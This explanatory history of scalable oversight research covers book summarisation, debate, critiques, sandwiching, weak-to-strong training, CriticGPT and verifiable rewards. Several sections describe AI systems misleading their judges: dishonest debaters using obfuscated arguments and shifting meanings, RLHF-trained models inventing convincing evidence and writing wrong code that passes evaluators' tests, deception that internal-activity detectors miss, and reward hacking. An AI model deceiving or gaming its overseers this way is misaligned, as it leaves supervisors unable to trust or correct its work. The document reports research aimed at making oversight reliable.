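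For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book in full, each wrote a summary, and they rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, people's summaries were clearly better, and the model's often read like a list of events.

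Some of the errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A contractor judging the next level up would have read about a proposal in the summary and had no reason to object. Details are also lost between levels, such as a clue in a mystery that matters only 200 pages later, or small signs of growing resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The whole-book summaries scored lower than the work at any single level because they contained errors accumulated from all the levels below. Training on the higher levels didn't help much, since a model trained only on the first batch of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on all the levels.

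Still, people had trained a model to summarize books, sometimes well, without any of them judging the whole task during training. The method also lets readers trace a statement they doubt in the final summary back to the original passage. But a program divided up the task, as in the toy problems of 2018, and books are unusually easy to divide. The researchers also knew how far the summaries fell short only because people had read 40 entire books.

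### Debates about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle stood in for AI systems. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a judge who found the puzzle confusing had to pick between them. Most of the later puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises as the ice melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

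Free-form debates were far from reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one to change the subject. The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. After several rounds, the judge had to rule only on a very narrow claim.

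The stricter rules made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest side. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but it doesn't displace more. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest side had too few characters to explain the switch.

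The team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which step is now in dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that suits its side. This is easy with an AI system, which can be saved and restarted. Human debaters instead agreed to go back and replay the debate if an answer had shifted. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. It also seemed to help in practice, but the team worked mainly by looking for tricks and fixing the rules, mostly among its own members. Its evidence is therefore a list of ways to mislead a judge rather than a success rate.

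Judges hired through an online platform were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team wanted judges who were careful but still needed the debate, so it began to accept only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Arguments too long for either side to check

The team found no fix for one trick, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. A debater makes a long argument that contains an error, and neither side knows where the error is. The honest debater can be certain that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

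Such arguments are surprisingly easy to build. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim $F$. They pick a statement $A$ that neither side can settle and that has about an even chance of being true, and then assert two things:

$$(1)\ A \qquad\qquad (2)\ A \Rightarrow F$$

A debater can defend a false claim $F$ in two steps, using an unsettled statement $A$. The first step is that $A$ is true, and the second is that if $A$ is true, then so is $F$. Because $F$ is false, exactly one of the steps is wrong. The first is wrong if $A$ is false, and the second is wrong if $A$ is true, but the opponent can't tell which. The debater then defends each step in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which makes four steps, still with exactly one error. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the wrong one.

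In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always point to the false half because he knew the true counts. When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater can say only that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees nearly the same thing, a long argument in which every step that anyone checks looks fine.

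Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove has smaller prime factors, though nobody has found them. A liar can claim that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors. The researchers didn't think this argument would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than proving they exist. They were more worried about physics, where they built obfuscated arguments for all the puzzles they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

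Banning long arguments wouldn't help, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments about these puzzles had around 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which is hard for someone who finds the subject confusing.

The discovery weakened the hope that debate could handle arguments of almost any length by following one line of reasoning through them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a verdict is trustworthy only if the argument is small enough for someone to find an error by searching, or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces what the judge can decide from the class PSPACE to the class MA, which is roughly what a checker can verify from a written proof using some random choices. Barnes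 and Christiano expected the same problem in amplification, where a question might be split into sub-questions that the model can't answer reliably.

They also doubted that many important decisions rest on arguments of the right kind. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because the same approach has worked on hundreds of similar problems. Turning that experience into steps a layperson can check might take an enormous argument, if it is possible at all.

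It remained unclear how general the problem was. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the planted errors, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. Theorists have since designed a form of debate that avoids the problem in theory, as long as the answer doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the steps.

### Written critiques

Judging a written critique is much easier than judging a debate, because the model points to one flaw and the person decides whether it is real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries that answer a question about a text. One text described, from a child's point of view, a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. A useful critique was that the story is set in a video game, since the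 king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve".

The researchers asked contractors to list all the flaws they could find in a summary. Half the time, the contractors also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help they found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summaries itself, contractors found at least one flaw in 78% of them with help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating was 4.9 instead of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Either people rated many summaries too generously without help, or the critiques led them to accept invalid criticisms.

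To tell these apart, the researchers had some contractors write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other contractors found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The summary writers also judged all the critiques, and considered 73% of those written without help valid, compared with 71% of those written with it, so the model's suggestions had not led people to accept many more bad criticisms. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The texts were short enough to read in full, though the instructions told people to read only as much as they needed.

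Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This is encouraging for using AI to help people oversee harder tasks, because it suggests that the helper can keep up with the model it checks. But Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell a good answer from a bad one with how well it could describe the flaw, and saw no clear sign that the gap was narrowing as models grew. Even large models may therefore detect flaws that they can't or don't describe.

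A person can act only on the flaws they know about. Even without intending to deceive, a model might give an answer a low score and then produce a vague or mistaken complaint about it. The person would dismiss the complaint and approve the answer. Saunders and colleagues also hadn't trained the critic against a writer that was learning to evade its criticism, and they said they didn't know whether the favourable trend would survive reinforcement learning.

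### Sandwiching

To test methods like these, researchers need to know the right answer, but the methods are meant for tasks where nobody knows it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a solution that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

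Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3's training data included more medical research than any doctor could read, along with a great deal of nonsense from the internet. The challenge was for people without medical training to get consistently good advice from the model without consulting a doctor or textbook. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same, though a popular myth would pass that test too.

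Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU, which contains exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading one normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they depended on the assistant to find information in the story. The results for each set came from four participants, with 100 questions per condition.

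| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of four people with assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the assistant scored much higher than either the assistant alone or they themselves did unaided. They had no special method and developed their own tricks. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence the rest of the conversation. They also restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked it up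 in the story.

The participants were worse at knowing when they were right. Their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false statements because they sounded plausible and were hard to check. A supervisor who trains a model on confident but wrong answers, or approves a release because of them, has no warning that anything is wrong.

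The design also made the task easier than the real problem. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which tricks worked, though their accuracy barely improved over the session. From each group of five, the researchers excluded one person who had scored far higher alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This was reasonable because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but the results therefore provide little evidence about whether an unreliable assistant helps or hinders someone who already outperforms it.

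Sandwiching works only while there are experts to do the grading. In the 2023 talk, Leike recommended a more general test that uses planted flaws, as the critique experiment did. Researchers take a real answer from a model and make a second version with a subtle mistake. Each participant sees one version, chosen at random, and tries to tell whether it contains the mistake, with or without help. Nobody has to know whether the original answer was good, only that the second version is worse. An audience member pointed out that people or their AI assistants might notice signs of tampering without understanding the mistake. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, especially if the same kind of model plants the mistakes and looks for them.

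### Questions nobody thinks to ask

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected to Cotra's proposal, arguing that people often don't understand what they want well enough to ask the right questions. In his example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap, simple fusion power generator. The design works, and the system answers every question about it truthfully, but the person never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If researchers judged the project by asking people how satisfied they were, it would look like a great success.

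Cotra agreed that work which looks good without being good was a major danger, and that the experts should therefore have no part in the training. Cotra also accepted that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but thought that trying it would help people find them. Wentworth replied that people had been attempting something similar for centuries, for example when a business owner who doesn't know the law works with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract, and saw no good general solution to this problem.

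The experiments of this period don't settle the dispute. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants the question and four possible answers, so nobody had to work out what to ask. Ought's judges came closer to Wentworth's situation, and they most often failed to notice that something was missing. The contract example seems fair but perhaps too pessimistic, since most business owners do get usable contracts. They rely on lawyers who know from earlier disputes what other clients forgot to ask, but a new kind of technology has no earlier disputes to learn from.

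In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought proposed supervising a model's reasoning process instead of its outcome. Training on outcomes rewards a model for whatever produces a good final score. In Ought's alternative, people and models break a task into steps that a person can understand, and the model is trained on whether each step is sound. This would be most useful for questions whose answers arrive too late to learn from, such as how a new gene will affect an ecosystem over 30 years. It would also reduce the incentive to game a final score, because training would not depend on one.

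Stuhlmüller set two conditions for such a system. The visible reasoning has to be complete and has to actually produce the conclusion, because the supervisor would learn nothing from an explanation added afterwards. The results also have to be as good as those of a system trained on outcomes, or developers won't use it. The second condition is hard to meet if Barnes and Christiano are right that experts know many things they can't lay out in steps. The proposal also doesn't fully answer Wentworth. A supervisor might approve every step in the design of the generator and still not notice that none of them is about weapons. But the supervisor would at least have a list of the questions the system considered, which a finished blueprint doesn't provide.

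### Leike's levels

By early 2023, people had judged work with several kinds of help, which had usually improved their judgments without making them reliable. Leike described how such help might be arranged in levels. Level one consists of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate alone. Level two adds those they can evaluate with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, level three adds those they can evaluate with one trained on level-two tasks, and so on. The codebase in Leike's example is at level two only if the assistant can find all the bugs. If proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test program, the person may need another assistant to check the test, which would move the task up a level.

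Leike admitted that he didn't know how to tell which level a task is on. From level three upwards, people use an assistant whose work they can't evaluate directly, so they have to know when to trust it. A capable model might be better than its supervisors at recognising levels. If it detected that they were treating a level-four task as level three, it could misbehave without being caught. People can also misjudge tasks when no model is scheming. The participants who were almost certain of 16 wrong answers had misjudged which questions they could handle with the help they had.

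The plan could succeed even if some tasks are on none of these levels. Leike wanted to use AI for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and claimed that this research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If so, level two alone would yield all the alignment research that is free of flaws a person could confirm once someone pointed them out. Some of that research might show how to supervise models on tasks that people can't evaluate with any stack of assistants, much as mathematicians can prove things about problems that no computer can solve.

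Leike acknowledged that a model doing this research might learn to fool its reviewers, but replied that the field would be in trouble anyway if evaluating research were no easier than producing it. A researcher with a good idea couldn't convince anyone else of it, so everyone would have to come up with it independently. Since good ideas do spread, people must be able to recognise at least some of them. But wrong ideas spread too. Physicists came to believe in the luminiferous aether by reading colleagues who were trying to be right, whereas a model might have learned to produce whatever its reviewers would approve.

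## 2023 and 2024: weak judges and strong models

Sandwiching is slow and expensive because it needs both non-experts and experts. From 2023, researchers mostly used cheaper substitutes for people supervising a stronger system. Some had a small language model supervise a much larger one. Others hid a text from judges who could easily have answered the question after reading it. The researchers had an answer key in both cases, so they could check immediately whether the supervision worked. The small models lacked ability, while the judges lacked only information, and most of the encouraging results about AI help in 2023 and 2024 came from the second setup.

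### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as supervisors at OpenAI. They first trained a small model on the correct answers to a task. That model then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on its labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the fully supervised strong model that the student covers:

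$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{fully supervised strong model} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the fully supervised model 80% and the student 75%, the student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is zero if the student is no better than its supervisor, and one if it matches the fully supervised model despite the bad labels.

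Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model could learn from its supervisor's labels without also learning the supervisor's mistakes, because it has already learned a great deal from its training text and the labels only have to indicate which task people want done. Suppose the supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If its mistakes are random, the only pattern in the labels is the right one. But if it reads every sarcastic review literally, the student model may learn that sarcastic praise is praise. Some early experiments in the paper are consistent with this, since students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. The method should therefore work best where supervisors are merely uncertain, and worst on tasks that are hard to supervise.

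The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment and drawing simple inferences, PGR was above 20% even when the student was far larger than its supervisor, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the reward model's task in RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

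Reward modelling is also the task closest to real oversight, because developers use it to pass people's judgements on to a model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The researchers could raise these numbers by using a different method for each task. On the language tasks, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Chess results improved when they trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without any ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their development work, so tuning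 alone doesn't explain the gains. Still, they knew which method suited which task only because they had the correct answers, and someone supervising a superhuman model would have to choose without them. Deciding when to stop training poses a similar problem, because when the gap was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes, before finishing even one pass through the training data.

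The confidence trick is also somewhat at odds with the idea of oversight, since it works by letting the student overrule its supervisor. For film reviews, people can use an answer key to confirm that the student was right to do so. Without a key, it is hard to tell a student that overrules people because it knows better from one that has learned the wrong task.

Burns and colleagues thought their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors. A future model that has trained on vast amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may give the answer its supervisor would have given, mistakes included. Their student models had no such practice at imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The students had probably also seen many of the tasks before, because people discuss things like simple science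 questions all over the internet. A superhuman model's best abilities may not appear in anybody's writing, which could make them harder to draw out. One small experiment is reassuring on this point, because a model that had learned from pictures without labels did much better than its supervisor, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to a training objective that can make the strong model fit the weak model's labels too closely. While the plans of 2018 tried to improve people's judgements, Burns and colleagues gave researchers some reason to think that a model could make good use of flawed judgements. They also gave researchers a score to improve, which AI agents raised in 2026.

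### Learning from easy problems

A supervisor who can't label hard problems correctly could also skip them and label only the easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on questions ranging from primary-school science to college physics, plus maths problems and trivia. They gave a model only easy examples, only hard examples or none, then tested it on hard questions. The definition of "easy" varied between runs, such as a lower school grade or fewer steps of reasoning. Easy examples usually produced 70 to 100% of the improvement that hard ones did.

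In many of the runs the model saw only eight or ten examples, too few to teach it college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out what the model already knows, and that their difficulty hardly affects this. That fits the hope behind the weak-to-strong experiments, but it also exposes a weakness of PGR, which measures progress from the weak supervisor's score. Hase and colleagues instead measured from the strong model's untrained score, because their large models often did far better untrained than a small model did after training. If the strong model in the earlier example already got 70% right before seeing any labels, the weak labels added only five percentage points, half the gain that perfect labels would have given, although the PGR is 75%.

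Easy examples can even be better training data than hard ones when the hard ones are mislabeled more often. On the high-school and college science questions, a model did better on the hard ones after training on easy examples with 10% of the labels wrong than on hard examples with 20% wrong. An error rate of 20% is realistic, since experts get more than that wrong on the hardest graduate-level questions. But easy examples helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science, the share of the improvement fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before, and they could use only questions that somebody had already answered.

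Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to the judge. They used competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and trained an evaluator to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, using only problems at levels 1 to 3. The evaluator then scored attempts at harder problems. When it helped choose among 1,024 attempts per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test, compared with 46.0% for a simple majority vote among 256 attempts. The test covers all five levels, but the gain was also clear on levels 4 and 5 alone. A smaller model trained with the evaluator's scores did better than one trained on the correct final answers to problems at all five levels.

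This probably works well in mathematics because a mistake in algebra looks similar in easy and hard problems. Someone who has judged many small experiments, or an evaluator that has learned from them, may not recognise what is wrong with a month of research, because the mistake may be of a kind that small experiments don't contain. Hase and colleagues took their results as a sign that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. That seems fair for subjects where harder problems mostly involve longer chains of familiar steps.

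### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In 2022, debates of one or two turns failed to make judges significantly more accurate on QuALITY, the test about long stories, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Its debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. Each debater had the story and defended one of the answers, using short quotations that software checked against the text. For comparison, judges also questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultations.

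The consultants revealed more of the story than the debaters did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%. A quotation seems to be stronger evidence when an opponent who has read the whole story can't answer it. In consultations, judges themselves had to elicit the passages that weakened the consultant's case. Failing to do so contributed to 52% of their mistakes, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

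When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultation. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultations. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and deceived poorly, so judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suspected that debate would become useful once models were better at arguing and deceiving.

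A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. The judges again couldn't see the story.

| Percentage of correct verdicts, story hidden | Judge alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
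|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | not tested | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | not tested | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges (2024) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, AI judges (2024) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

In the most hopeful finding, AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the truth than when they defended a falsehood. With a single consultant, more persuasion led to more mistakes. Developers can measure a debater's win rate without knowing the right answer, so they could in principle make judges more accurate by training debaters to win. The finding was the first real support, with language models on both sides, for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Honest debaters could still improve, since they had chosen their quotations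 badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

Much of the judges' accuracy depended on the certified quotations, though. Without them, accuracy fell, because a liar could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell. AI judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, so for those judges, at least, the arguments helped the liar more than the honest debater. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find bare quotations hard to follow. They also expected that any useful form of debate would need evidence the judge could verify.

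In both studies the judge hadn't seen the text but could have understood it. Readers with plenty of time answer about nine in ten of these questions correctly. The judge in the debate about the online shop was in a similar position, since they hadn't read 100,000 lines of code but could easily follow the three that mattered. This kind of help is useful to people with too much to read, but the experiments don't cover people faced with a proof they couldn't follow even with all the pages in front of them.

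### Debates for a judge who lacks ability

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine collections, and four language models acted as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters. Three of the collections came with an article that only the debaters could see. On those questions, debate beat both consultancy and answering without the article for every judge except the weakest. But giving the judge the article worked best.

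The other collections included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the judge had all the information the debaters had. Debate still beat consultancy but hardly improved on letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than without one. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had also seen no benefit from debate in a few side experiments of that kind.

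The difference makes sense because a judge who hasn't read the story can use a genuine quotation straight away, while a judge who can't do the algebra needs that skill to choose between two confident derivations. Debate is supposed to get around this by narrowing the dispute to a step the judge can check, as in the counting of primes, but the debaters in these studies exchanged arguments and didn't have to narrow the dispute. Extra rounds made no difference to accuracy.

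Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that chose which answer to defend. This is more realistic than making them defend the wrong answer half the time, since a real system would usually pick the answer it thinks is right. Judges believed these consultants about as readily when they were wrong as when they were right, so training a model on those verdicts would reinforce the mistakes it already made. When another model had to argue against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, although they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. The extra rejections are probably worth accepting in training, where catching errors matters most.

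The researchers stayed fairly optimistic because the judge models had been trained to answer questions, not to judge debates, and the debaters hadn't been trained to win. With only four judges, the study also couldn't show how the benefit of debate changes as the gap in ability widens, which other researchers began to measure in 2025. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy. This was true of both sceptics and people who accepted the scientific consensus, though people with mainstream views benefited most. Because the experiment compared debate with consultancy, it doesn't show how much debate improves on what people can do alone. By the end of 2024, debate looked like a good way to inform a judge, but there was little evidence that it could make up for a judge's lack of skill.

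### A critic for ChatGPT's code

OpenAI tried a simpler form of help on real work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiques code written by ChatGPT. Raters who can't find the bugs also can't tell which critique is right, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The same contractors then compared critiques of that code, knowing what a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs subtle, they also checked that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

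CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Some didn't know a particular software library, and most made fewer comments than the models did. McAleese and colleagues had no doubt that better human reviewers existed, but the ones in the study were the kind of people whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

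Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. People helped by filtering CriticGPT's comments, so the combined reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those by unaided people. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also invents more. For a given number of false alarms, a person working with CriticGPT found more real bugs than CriticGPT could alone.

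The contractors now mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed was likely to stay missed. In the 2022 critique experiment, people with a model's help had found more flaws than people working alone. By 2024, a person with a critic was no better at finding problems than the critic alone, and helped mainly by judging which problems were real.

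CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Even so, some of the ratings used to train ChatGPT were clearly too high.

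The code samples were short, and each fitted in a single file, so the experiment left out bugs like the one in the online shop. The researchers didn't train a new model on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code, and they warned that a critic might introduce consistent errors of its own. They still concluded that models had already passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their output without help, which is where the lines cross on Leike's diagram. But Leike, who co-wrote the paper, was a little less worried about hired raters that summer.

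### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A judge's weaknesses do more damage when a model trains on the verdicts. Researchers had long predicted this, but most of the evidence came from models deliberately made deceptive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports an experiment in which researchers applied a fairly ordinary version of RLHF to two small open models and told neither to mislead anyone.

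One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its 35 human evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to assess each one and could run their own tests. The rise in the evaluators' error rates after RLHF is starkest for the wrong answers:

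| Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (%) | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

On the reading questions, people who saw a wrong answer from the model after RLHF were more likely to accept it than to reject it. Lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine out of ten of them made more mistakes than they had on the earlier programs.

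The earlier question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and it invented much more plausible evidence, including statistics. Evaluators of the programming model typically tried two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. After this training, wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote, whereas earlier ones had usually failed the first. The code also became harder to read, which left people even more dependent on their tests. In one example, the new program fooled its evaluator although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The old program passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to spot.

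The conclusion may not hold for evaluators with more time, because nobody can read a passage of several thousand words properly in three minutes. These evaluators were partly in the position of a judge without the text. The time limits are fairly realistic, however, because companies often rely on ratings from people who spend about a minute on each answer. The reward for programs also came from a simulation of human judgement, though its verdicts matched people's almost as well as people's matched each other's.

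The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but here it did little better than guessing. A detector that finds deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises by itself. Developers who read a few samples may not notice anything wrong either, because the samples are persuasive to them too.

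More recent work on persuasion also casts some doubt on the idea that truth has a natural advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for the truth gave AI models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive overall. When people weren't confident to begin with, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in debates, where an opponent could object and the judge could rely on the quotations.

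The problem that people had predicted with RLHF appeared in the 2024 experiment, at least with hurried evaluators. The experiment also suggested a remedy for tasks that have an answer key. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, using the full set of tests to check programs, the models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong.

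## From 2024: training on tasks that a program can grade

Rewarding the models in the 2024 experiment for correct answers instead of convincing ones required an answer key and a full set of tests. Answer keys and tests are plentiful in mathematics and programming. From late 2024, AI developers put much more effort into training models on verifiable rewards, which a program computes, so they no longer needed people to rate each answer in these subjects.

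### A program in place of the rater

The training repeats four steps:

1. People collect problems with checkable answers, such as competition questions with an answer key or programming exercises with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program grades every attempt, usually with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the key, and in programming it runs the tests.
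4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones and less likely to produce attempts like the failures.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published a detailed account of this kind of training with its R1 model in January 2025. In the fourth step, it compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, it counts in the adjustment with the weight

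$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need harder problems as the model improves.

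An early version, R1-Zero, learned this way without human ratings or worked solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Nobody taught it to check its work, but its answers grew longer and it began to go back over earlier steps. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this stage because it had found that they can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. DeepSeek still used reward models on the finished R1 to make it helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, where no program could grade the answers.

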